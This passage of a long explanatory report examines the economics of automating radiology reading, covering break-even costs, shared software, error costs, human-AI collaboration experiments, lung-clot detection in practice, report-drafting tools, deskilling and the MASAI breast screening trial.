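The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, was the source of the 420 tasks. Its model put the figure at 23% of wages for visual tasks, according to *Rethinking The Impact AI Might Have On Work*. The newer figure is less than half as large, even though it allows for partial automation. In both models, most visual work was not worth automating one firm at a time.

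If all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share one system, the proportion of pay worth automating rises from 10.8% to 96.7%. If the whole economy shares one system for each task, the proportion reaches 99.6%, of which full automation accounts for 95.8 percentage points.

These results only partly support the paper's main conclusion, that partial automation is "often the long-run cost-minimizing outcome". Partial automation is the main outcome when each firm builds its own system, but it covers less than 4% of the pay in question when all firms share one. The shared case is more relevant to hospitals, which mostly buy diagnostic software from companies that sell to many of them, and in that case the model points towards fully automating the task of looking at the images.

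Complicated tasks are the exception. The model predicts no full automation for zoologists, even when a whole industry shares the software, because identifying an animal means choosing among some 250 species. Software would take over almost all the visual work of airport baggage screeners, whose tasks have at most 15 categories. Li and colleagues do not report a separate result for radiologists. Deciding whether to recall a woman after a mammogram looks more like baggage screening, while writing a full report on a chest X-ray or a brain scan is closer to zoology.

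### A break-even example

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of volume. Suppose a read costs $12 and δ is 0.6. A hospital can buy software that does half of the automatable work (r = 0.5) for $250,000 a year, or software that does all of it (r = 1) for $700,000 a year. Neither price depends on the number of reads.

The cheaper software saves 0.6 × 0.5 × $12 = $3.60 a read, so it breaks even at $250,000 ÷ $3.60, or about 69,400 reads a year. The more expensive software saves $7.20 a read and breaks even at about 97,200 reads a year. But it costs $450,000 more than the cheaper software and saves an extra $3.60 a read, so it becomes the better choice only at 125,000 reads a year.

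| Reads a year | No software | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $600,000 | $670,000 | $940,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,090,000 | $1,180,000 |
| 125,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 |
| 200,000 | $2,400,000 | $1,930,000 | $1,660,000 |

Full automation would save a hospital with 100,000 reads $20,000 a year compared with using no software, but automating half as much would save it $110,000. A sales pitch that compares full automation only with no software would be accurate but would leave out the larger saving.

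### Sharing the software

Suppose that ten hospitals, each with 30,000 reads a year, share the software and split the cost equally. The break-even points for each hospital fall to a tenth of what they were, about 6,900 reads for partial automation and 12,500 for full automation, both well below the number of reads each hospital does.

| Yearly cost per hospital | No software | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
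| Each buys alone | $360,000 | $502,000 | $844,000 |
| Ten share | $360,000 | $277,000 | $214,000 |
| Ten share, with local costs | $360,000 | $317,000 | $324,000 |

Sharing moves these hospitals directly from no automation to full automation. Li and colleagues find the same shift in their results for the whole economy, for the same reason.

The last row adds costs that hospitals can't share. Each hospital has to connect the software to its own systems, test it on its own patients and keep watching for errors. This adds an assumed $40,000 a year for partial automation and $110,000 for full automation, where no radiologist is looking at the images to notice problems. With those figures, partial automation is slightly cheaper again. The case for partial automation when hospitals share software therefore depends heavily on these local costs. Li and colleagues' cost formula leaves them out when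 firms share software, because it spreads all engineering costs across the firms.

The effect of volume is clear in real prices. In *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies*, Bashir, Kik and colleagues (2022) priced four products that check chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using costs from Pakistan. They assumed that a junior radiologist would still spend 5% of working time on difficult images, so this is partial automation with a high r. They compared volumes from 10,000 to 90,000 X-rays per van or clinic.

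| | Cost per X-ray |
|---|---|
| Radiologists, mobile van | $0.93 |
| Radiologists, clinic | $0.70 |
| CAD4TB (one-off licence) | $0.25 to $2.33 |
| InferRead (one-off licence) | $0.19 to $2.78 |
| Lunit (price depends on volume) | $0.94 to $1.69 |
| qXR (price depends on volume) | $0.95 to $1.90 |

The products with a one-off licence cost two to four times as much as a radiologist at the lowest volume and about a third as much at the highest. The others never became clearly cheaper than a radiologist, because their makers charge more as the number of X-rays grows. For a buyer who pays per read, whether automation saves money depends on the price per read, whatever the volume. In the invented example, the break-even price for partial automation would be $3.60 per read.

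The low end of the range can take years to reach. Bashir and colleagues assumed that a van screens 34,560 people a year and a clinic 11,520. The van would need about two and a half years to get through 90,000 X-rays. The clinic would need nearly eight, which is longer than the five-year system life that Li and colleagues assume. For Pakistan's national tuberculosis plan, which involves very large numbers of X-rays, Bashir and colleagues estimated that software would add $2.65 million to $19.23 million in costs over four years, depending on the product, and that radiologists would add $23.97 million.

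The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* advises health programmes to budget for hardware maintenance, updates, training and data governance as well as the software licence.

### Volumes and wages that move

The model holds the number of reads fixed. In the invented example, partial automation at 100,000 reads saves the hospital $110,000 a year. Each further read then costs $8.40 instead of $12, so doctors may order more of them. If they order 13% more, the hospital's bill is back to $1.2 million. Patients have had 13,000 extra scans, which may be a good thing, but the hospital has saved nothing. Whether demand for reads grows this way is a question about the market for radiologists.

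Most hospitals pay radiologists salaries, but the model also prices their time by the minute. If software frees 30% of three radiologists' reading time, the payroll stays the same unless someone works fewer hours, the hospital drops a planned hire, or the radiologists use the time for work the hospital would otherwise have paid for. Until then, the only change in the accounts is the $250,000 for the software.

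Lower wages raise the number of reads that partial automation needs to break even. If the cost of a read falls by half to $6, that number rises from 69,400 to about 139,000. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, a study of software in breast screening, includes a scenario in which an outside company reads the mammograms for €4.80 per examination. At that price, the software raised the cost of screening by €31,752, though it still saved €28,120 once the researchers counted the cost of treating cancer. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* describes the NHS programme, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. If that doubles the labour cost of an examination, it halves the break-even volume.

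Widespread automation could partly reduce the financial incentive for further automation. If software reduces demand for radiologists and their pay falls, human reading becomes cheaper and the next hospital saves less by switching. A shortage of radiologists that pushed their pay up would have the opposite effect.

### When general models get cheaper

Li and colleagues assume that a firm starts with a ready-made network and pays to tune it. They base the price of labels on the worker's own pay, so tuning gets very expensive for expert work. They also assume that eight people label each image and that the firm replaces the whole collection six times a year. On these assumptions, labeling one training image for the $12 read would cost $57.60 each time, or about $1,600 over five years. Ten thousand images would cost about $16 million over the same period.

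Radiology departments rarely need to pay that cost, because their old reports supply flawed but nearly free labels. The formula probably overstates the cost of training software to read X-rays, and so understates how much of the work is worth automating.

General-purpose models may cut the cost further, because a hospital can use one with little or no tuning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates, based on models released up to December 2025, that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five to tenfold a year. Estimates vary a lot, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures for different tests from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

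Those rates describe the price of running a model, which was already a small part of κ, so they shouldn't be applied directly to κ. Cheap general models matter because they could replace the labelled images and the tuning, but hospitals would still need local testing and engineers to connect the software to their systems. The models also have to be good enough, and they did badly on ClinEdge's deliberately tricky cases.

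If they do become good enough, the arithmetic is the same as for sharing. If both software prices in the invented example fell by 80%, partial automation would break even at about 13,900 reads, and full automation would overtake it at 25,000. *The last mile problem in AI*, a Brookings article by researchers from the earlier project, predicts a quick phase of automation for tasks that are already economical to automate, then a slower one for tasks that need large falls in cost or new business models. Diagnostic software already has such a business model, since companies sell one product to many hospitals.

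### When errors cost more than reading

For medicine, the most serious omission in Li and colleagues' analysis is the cost of errors. They ask only whether software matches the accuracy of existing workers and give no credit for exceeding it. They defend this by arguing that software as good as a human will almost always become affordable before software that is better, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict when firms will automate. But a hospital choosing between two products also needs to know how much their mistakes will cost.

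Misses and false alarms have to be counted separately, because they differ so much in price. The change in the cost of errors, per person screened, is

(share with the disease × rise in miss rate × cost of a miss) + (share without it × rise in false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

The hospital in the earlier example saves $110,000 a year on 100,000 reads. Suppose those reads are screening mammograms, 600 of the women have cancer, a false alarm costs $500 in further tests, and a missed cancer costs $50,000. These figures are also invented. If the software lowers specificity from 98.5% to 98%, the 497 extra false alarms cost $248,500, more than twice the saving. If it lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, six more cancers go undetected, at a cost of $300,000.

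Better accuracy has just as large an effect in the other direction. With the 6.7-point gain in sensitivity from the MASAI trial, this hospital would find 40 more cancers, worth $2 million at the assumed price. The saving in reading time is small by comparison, so software that saved no time could still be worth buying.

In *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025) included the cost of errors in a model of American breast screening. The model counts the cost of the software, the radiologist if one reads the mammogram, follow-up if the result is positive, and expected legal costs if a cancer is missed. They tested it on data from a 2016–17 contest for mammography software. The cheapest arrangement used software to clear the low-risk mammograms and radiologists to read the rest, and it cost 17.5% to 30.1% less than using radiologists alone.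 Partial automation is again the cheapest option, but here the reason is that the algorithms were good at recognising clearly normal images and not good enough to be trusted with the others. Fixed costs play no part, because software in this model costs the same for every mammogram. Ahsen and colleagues also prove that full automation becomes cheapest once the software performs above a certain level.

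A key quantity in their model is the cost of a follow-up divided by the cost of a missed cancer. With the invented prices, it is $500 ÷ $50,000, or 1%. The organisation uses the same ratio to decide whom to recall, since follow-up is worth paying for only when a woman's chance of having cancer is above 1%.

The decision then depends on the cost assigned to a missed cancer. Ahsen and colleagues count only the healthcare organisation's expected payments for legal claims. This makes sense for predicting how the organisation will behave, but it leaves out what the woman loses. If a full accounting put the cost of a miss at $200,000, the ratio would fall to 0.25%, and women with a risk between 0.25% and 1% ought to be recalled even though the hospital would not recall them based on its own costs. In a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign statement about the study, Ahsen also warns that organisations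 may avoid automation even where it is cost-effective if courts hold software to a stricter standard than doctors.

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* uses a model to compare double reading by radiologists with software working alone. The software missed 85 cancers, against 144 for the radiologists, but it produced 4,097 false positives. Total costs rose by 1.35 million Singapore dollars, even though no radiologist had to read the mammograms. The programme might still be good value, because the extra health cost about 18,700 Singapore dollars per quality-adjusted life year (QALY).

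In the Swedish analysis, using software plus one radiologist for every woman saved €8,439 in screening costs compared with ordinary double reading, and gained 8.8 QALYs. The cheapest option, letting software alone clear the low-risk mammograms, with one radiologist for the others, saved €29,376 but gained only 5.2 QALYs. Moving from the first option to the second saves about €5,800 for each QALY given up, much less than the £25,000 or more that England's NICE is willing to pay to gain one.

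## How cases are divided between software and specialists

The cost model assumes that a specialist does only the work the software leaves undone. In most hospitals that use such software, the specialist instead sees its answer, forms her own opinion and has to reconcile the two. She can be less accurate than the software alone.

In an invented example, a radiologist and a program each judge whether a disease is present on 100 X-rays. Both are right on 80 and both are wrong on 5. Only the program is right on 10, and only the radiologist is right on 5, so the program scores 90 and the radiologist 85. If she always knew which judgment was right when they disagreed, together they would score 95. If she chose at random, they would average 87.5, which is worse than the program alone. To beat the program, she has to settle more than 10 of the 15 disagreements correctly.

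Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a review of more than 100 experiments, which suggests that people and AI may each do better alone than together when making decisions. Only three of the experiments divided the work according to who was better at each part.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this by recruiting 227 professional radiologists to read old chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group.

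The researchers gave radiologists one of four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the software's predictions, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or all three. The software, CheXpert, is a 2019 neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a probability for each finding without using the clinical history. The radiologists used a slider to give their own probabilities, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

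Most of these findings have no definitive test. The researchers therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to estimate the probability of each finding, and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

Radiologists vary so much in skill that comparing separate groups would have required a very large number of them, so each radiologist worked both with and without the software. One group of 159 saw different patients in each condition. The 33 in Vietnam read images from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget the images. The remaining 35 read images from 50 patients without the software and then read them again with it.

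The software had an AUC of 0.85, which made it more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its predictions did not significantly improve their accuracy, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history did help, reducing the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict by 4%.

When the radiologists could see the software's predictions, their probabilities moved 18% closer to those predictions. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided reading with the software's prediction did better than the radiologists, reaching an AUC of 0.88.

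The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses canceled out. Seeing the software's prediction made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a very low probability, but less accurate when the probability was middling. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was wrong.

### Two errors in using the software's output

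A perfect reasoner could never do worse by seeing a prediction, because she could always disregard it. Agarwal and colleagues find that radiologists make two errors. They give the software's evidence too little weight compared with their own, which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treat the software's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come largely from the same X-ray, and so in effect count the same evidence twice (signal dependence neglect).

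Suppose 10% of patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The software bases its estimate only on this shadow and also reports 25%. The report gives her no new information, so the probability is still 25%. If she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again and gets 9 to 9, or 50%.

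This can change what happens to the patient. Judging by their recommendations, the typical radiologist in the experiment treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss. Someone with those priorities should recommend follow-up when the probability of disease is above one in three, so the patient would have more tests if the estimate were 50% but not if it were 25%.

Double counting can also push a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose she puts the probability of pneumonia at 40%, and the software, working from the same image, gives 25%. That is probably a reason to lower her estimate. But if she treats the 25% as separate evidence, it counts in favour of pneumonia because it is above the 10% average, and she goes up to 67%. The radiologists in the experiment made a milder version of this mistake. When the software's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on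 average after seeing it, while correct reasoning would have lowered them.

The researchers estimated the size of both errors with this equation:

log odds with software = *b* × software's evidence + *d* × log odds from own reading

The software's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction changes the odds. That factor is three in the pneumonia example. A perfect reasoner has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence she does not already have. The version that best fits the radiologists has *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, and makes no allowance for overlap. Those weights take the radiologist in the example to about 34% instead of 50%, because underweighting the software cancels much of the double counting.

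Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who only underweights the software still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and does better than she would without it. The explanation therefore depends on double counting. The evidence for double counting depends on a statistical model, which assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything that she and the software both noticed in the image. The main result, that the predictions did not help on average, comes directly from the randomised comparison and doesn't need this assumption.

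Brief training did not prevent the errors. Before they started, all the participants saw figures on the software's accuracy and 50 example cases with its output. About 60% had already used AI tools for radiology.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) based a theory on the same double counting in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their model, whether software helps or harms a person's decisions depends on the software's ability and how much its knowledge overlaps with the person's. If they are right, a radiologist might gain more from a program that uses information she lacks than from a slightly more accurate one that analyzes the same image.

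### Which cases should go to whom

If showing radiologists the software's output does not help, a hospital can instead divide cases between the software and the radiologists. A delegation rule sends each case to software alone, to a specialist alone, or to a specialist who sees the software's output. The MASAI trial used a similar but simpler rule, in which one or two radiologists read each mammogram, depending on the software's score.

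Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out the best rule for cloudy areas in the lungs. At each level of the software's probability, the rule picks the option with the lowest value of

*m* × expected errors + cost of the radiologist's time

where *m* is the cost of a missed finding in dollars, and a false alarm counts as a fraction of a miss. They set the cost of a radiologist's read at $10, about what they had paid, and the cost of the software's at zero.

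The result depends heavily on *m*. If a miss costs $100, a $10 read is worth buying only where the radiologist would make at least 10 fewer errors per 100 cases than the software. Radiologists working alone made errors equivalent to about 12 misses per 100 cases, so the software would have to make about 22 to justify the read. Its error rate is rarely that high, so the rule assigns it almost every case. If a miss costs $10,000, the radiologist needs to prevent only one miss per 1,000 cases.

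When misses are costly enough, the rule sends 51% of cases to radiologists, who read most of them without seeing the software's output. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, this produces fewer errors and saves $4.90 per case, because the $10 reading fee is avoided on the other 49%.

If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the rule would instead have them see the software's output in every case they read. Even at $10,000 per miss, the software would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would have reached the same decision in those cases.

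The $4.90 is harder to save in a real hospital because the rule deals with one finding at a time, and a radiologist who has to check for other findings cannot skip the X-ray. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they read a random mixture, but they might read them differently once they realised that the software had removed the easy ones.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a rule that accounts for this change in behaviour. The rule requires the software's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the cases it rates at 80% are positive. If the software gives a probability *x* and decides alone, it will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The designer measures V(*x*), the share of cases that people get right when they are told *x*. The software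 decides the cases where its probability of being right is higher than V(*x*), and a person who has seen *x* decides the rest.

They tested the rule on fact-checking, not on medical images. Members of the American public judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first stage, 1,501 people supplied the data for V. When GPT-4o put a statement at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so it was worth asking them. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. A second group of participants then tried five arrangements:

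| Who decides | What people see | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Software if confident, people otherwise | Software's probability | 74.9% |
| Software if confident, people otherwise | Only the average for the cases they receive | 74.7% |
| People always | One of three levels, like a traffic light | 72.5% |
| People always | Software's probability | 72.3% |
| People always | Only the average for all cases | 68.9% |

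GPT-4o alone would have been right on 73.3% of cases. People who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves did slightly worse, but much better than people without its help. Letting GPT-4o decide the cases it was confident about added 2.6 percentage points. With those cases decided, showing people its probabilities on the remaining ones added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

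Both studies therefore support dividing the cases between people and software rather than having both work on the same ones, though for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave the software about the right weight but trusted their own judgement too much, whereas the radiologists gave the software too little weight.

A hospital could not copy the thresholds of 33% and 69%, because the fact-checking rule treats all mistakes as equally bad, and in cancer screening a miss is much worse than a false alarm. The method can use other goals, so V could measure the total harm from errors instead. The hospital would have to measure V on its own radiologists and patients.

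Better software also changes the best division. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in their calculations, the best rule still assigned people a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one, and was only negligibly more accurate than the software alone. In radiology, specialists would keep an advantage longest where they have information the software lacks, such as the clinical history that helped them in the experiment. General-purpose models can also use that history if the hospital supplies it.

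Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, present a method that decides whether to ask a person, what to show her and how to combine her answer with the software's. It can adjust to a change in the cost of her time without retraining, which would be useful on a night shift with one radiologist. In tests that included recorded decisions by radiologists, it performed as well as or better than the comparison methods.

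### Lung-clot scans in ordinary practice

Experiments with old X-rays cannot show how radiologists behave after years of using the same software. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) studied the use of software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 CT scans and 389 radiologists in one American health system from 2012 to 2024. Eight sites adopted the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

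When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a heat map. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so the software worked as a second opinion and hardly ever as triage.

On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the gap may only reflect how rare clots are. Only the software found a clot on 1.7% of scans, and only the radiologist found one on 1.6%. Because the software flagged only about one scan in nine, a similar number of disagreements makes up a much larger share of its positive results than of its negative ones.

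Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results in the first year and about 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the alerts were usually right, started to defer to the software, or worried about being sued if they overruled it and were wrong. The data can't separate these explanations because the study has no independent record of which patients had clots. Later scans are little help, because only 3.8% of patients had another one within 30 days and a clot can clear with treatment in that time.

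Radiologists differed widely in how often they agreed with the software, and some still rejected about half of its positive results after five years. They inspected alerts by resting the pointer on them. Those who inspected a moderate share of alerts agreed with 91% of positive results, while those who inspected the fewest and those who inspected the most each agreed with 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who inspected the fewest were bypassing the software and those who inspected the most were checking it closely. If so, a hospital can't tell from an agreement rate whether its radiologists are using the software well.

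The average number of these scans that each radiologist read per month rose from 5.3 to 10.4. Each would have had to read more even without the software, because demand for the scans had been growing for years before it arrived and the number of radiologists reading them fell from 309 in the earlier period to 187 in the later one. Ten scans a month is also a small part of a radiologist's job, so the increase is weak evidence of a gain in total output. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis rose from 3.57 to 3.72 hours, but that includes the wait for the scanner and does not measure reading time.

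In the paper's data, mortality within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13%, an increase more than five times its standard error, although the paper's summary reports no change in mortality. Mortality within 90 days rose from 7.05% to 7.73%, and mortality within a year barely changed, from 11.71% to 11.84%. This is not good evidence that the software harmed anyone, because patients in the later period may well have been sicker. That period includes the Covid-19 pandemic, and the share of scans ordered by emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%.

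The same problem affects every before-and-after figure in the study. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate causal effects by comparing sites that already had the software with sites still waiting for it, and by using the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. They have not yet published those results.

Results from other hospitals offer little evidence that such software speeds up care. A Yale team reported in April 2026 that using software to triage lung-clot scans did not shorten report turnaround or length of stay, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). At Northwell Health, Aidoc's software agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of 32,501 scans, according to *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026). The software missed 15% of the confirmed clots in that study, but radiologists found them, according to the trade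 magazine RT.

These two figures are compatible because most scans show no clot. If 100 of 1,000 patients have one, software that misses 15 and raises 6 false alarms matches a perfect radiologist on 97.9% of scans. But if radiologists had accepted every negative result without looking at the scan, they would have missed about one clot in seven.

### Drafted reports and reading time

Generative models that draft whole reports are meant to save more time than software that only flags findings. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Langlotz says detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to work out which alerts are false.

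Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that by late June radiology practices were already using some report-drafting products in ethically approved research studies, although the FDA had not authorised any. One is from Cognita, which was founded by Stanford researchers and is now owned by a large American radiology practice.

Most reports of time savings come from people with a product to sell. Hall (2026) reports in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* that Cognita's software made reading chest X-rays 18% more efficient, but the figure comes from the company's own preliminary data. If it means 18% more reads per hour, each read takes about 15% less time. That is close to the published 15% productivity gain on plain X-rays that Langlotz cites.

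Rad AI's product automates a smaller part of the work. The radiologist reads the image and dictates the findings, and the software writes the summary at the end. Imaging Technology News reports a claim that this saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, or 11%. In the same article, a Rad AI co-founder says reporting used to take 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day. Both figures are best treated as a supplier's estimates until a hospital has timed its own staff.

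How much time a draft saves depends on how often it needs correcting. Suppose a radiologist takes 60 seconds to write a report, 30 seconds to check a draft and another 60 to repair a bad one. If one draft in five is bad, she spends an average of 42 seconds per report and saves 18. If half are bad, she saves nothing. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, says in Palmer's article that drafts bring no benefit if they cover only simple cases or if radiologists do not trust them.

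Current drafts need checking. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who has evaluated more than ten of these models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings, and that they can still invent findings. A radiologist can easily correct a wrong measurement if she notices it, but a finding missing from a fluent report is harder to catch because nothing in the text prompts her to look for it.

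Agarwal and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to generative AI. Their radiologists had already done most of the work of reading an image by the time they weighed up a probability, and the software saved them no time. If generative AI drafts the report, some loss of accuracy might be worth accepting for greater speed, and a hospital needs to measure both.

### Overreliance and loss of skill

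The easiest way for a radiologist to save more time with a drafted report is to check it less carefully. This raises the risk of automation bias, the tendency to give software more weight than it deserves. The 227 radiologists in the experiment gave the software too little weight on average, but they had to enter their own probability for every finding. A radiologist who leaves a drafted report unchanged accepts the software's answer, so the experiment may understate the risk of automation bias. Hong raised this worry with Palmer, asking whether radiologists dilute their expertise by accepting mediocre reports.

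People put in less effort when software reports high confidence. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it as certainly true than when it gave a probability of 50%. Some of this reduction is sensible, and it made people's own information only slightly less precise. Reduced effort would matter more in a hospital if the software were wrong about a rare disease but reported high confidence.

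Throughout the lung-clot study, radiologists overruled 2% to 3% of the software's negative results, but they disagreed with its alerts much less often as the study went on. The steady rate for negative results is mildly reassuring, because wrongly accepting one leaves a clot untreated. It is weak evidence, though, since radiologists could have missed more clots without changing how often they disagreed.

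Specialists who rely on software may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used the software.

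The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived with those they performed without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

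Researchers who responded through the UK's Science Media Centre doubted that the software was the cause. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The patients were also different, and those in the second period may have had fewer adenomas.

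Another figure from the study supports the doubters. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which is also below the 28.4% they found before it was introduced. Loss of skill could explain part of this drop if the software only partly compensated for it. A heavier workload or a change in patients would explain the drop at least as well.

The study is a good reason to check whether radiologists lose skill, but it is weak evidence of how much they would lose, because colonoscopy depends on handling the camera as well as recognising what it shows. A stronger test would randomly assign some specialists to use software for a year and others to work without it, then have both groups read the same cases unaided. Delegation may need a separate version of this test, because a radiologist who sees only the cases that are difficult for software gets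 less practice at recognising normal images.

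## Breast screening, where software replaces a second reader

Researchers have tested partial automation more thoroughly in breast screening than anywhere else. Many European programmes have two specialists read every mammogram, which catches cancers that one reader would miss. But as Chae (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, it also doubles the labour in a job where the vast majority of examinations are negative. A programme with two readers can give most of the second reads to software and still have a radiologist look at every image.

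### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The MASAI trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for breast screening every 18 months to two years. Of the 106,106 women who came during the trial, 172 opted out. A computer randomly assigned half of the rest to ordinary double reading and half to reading with a commercial program called Transpara.

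Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Examinations with the software's top score of 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to look at the image first and turn the marks on at the end. They were also told to recall any woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Any reader could refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

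The developers had set the software to give a 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but in the trial it did so for only 7.2%. Radiologists did 61,248 reads for 53,043 women with the software, 44% fewer than the 109,692 reads they did for 52,872 women without it.

| Reads per 1,000 women | Double reading | With software |
|---|---|---|
| First reads | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Second reads | 1,000 | 79 |
| Meetings and other extra reads | 75 | 76 |
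| Total | 2,075 | 1,155 |

The 79 second reads include 7 for women whose mammograms the software failed to score. The software therefore saved 920 reads per 1,000 women. As long as a radiologist reads every image, a programme with two readers can't save much more than this, because the first read alone is about half of the work. Chae describes a Norwegian study of past examinations that estimated a saving of about 70%, but 2.7% of the cancers found at screening would have been missed. A saving that large is possible only if many images are never read by a radiologist.

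### More cancers, few extra false alarms

Radiologists with the software found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), and radiologists without it found 262 (5.0 per 1,000). The group with the software therefore found 29% more (confidence interval 9% to 51%). That group also recalled 83 more women for further tests, but the extra cancers account for 76 of those recalls, leaving only seven more false alarms. Lowering a threshold usually adds far more false alarms for each extra case found, as it did in the chest X-ray figures from Greater Manchester.

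The gain grew during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the first analysis, of 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The final rates were 6.4 and 5.0, which implies that among the last 26,000 women radiologists found roughly 7 cancers per 1,000 with the software and 4.5 without it. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and trust it more. Chance could also explain much of the change, since the last group had only about 150 cancers.

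These results look better than those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists were no more accurate when they could see the software's predictions. One difference is that MASAI's radiologists saw a score for how likely cancer was before they began reading. Hernström and colleagues intended this to make them more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones. The radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the software's highest-risk group, so they were not simply following its scores. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the way the second reads were allocated.

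Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested a simpler substitution, with software replacing one of the two readers for every woman. One radiologist plus software found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. This 4% gain is much smaller than MASAI's, and the two studies used different software and workflows. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the national programme introduced software, and reading work fell by 33.5%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Detection rose in all three cases, but the results don't provide a single figure that another country could expect.

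MASAI used one version of one AI program, with X-ray machines from one manufacturer. Most of its 16 radiologists read thousands of mammograms a year, and they recalled only about 2% of women. A screening programme with less experienced readers or a higher recall rate might get different results.

### Interval cancers and the "12% reduction"

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round. Readers miss some that are visible on the mammogram, while others grow quickly afterwards. MASAI mainly tested whether using the software would lead to more interval cancers, since most women's mammograms now had one reader instead of two.

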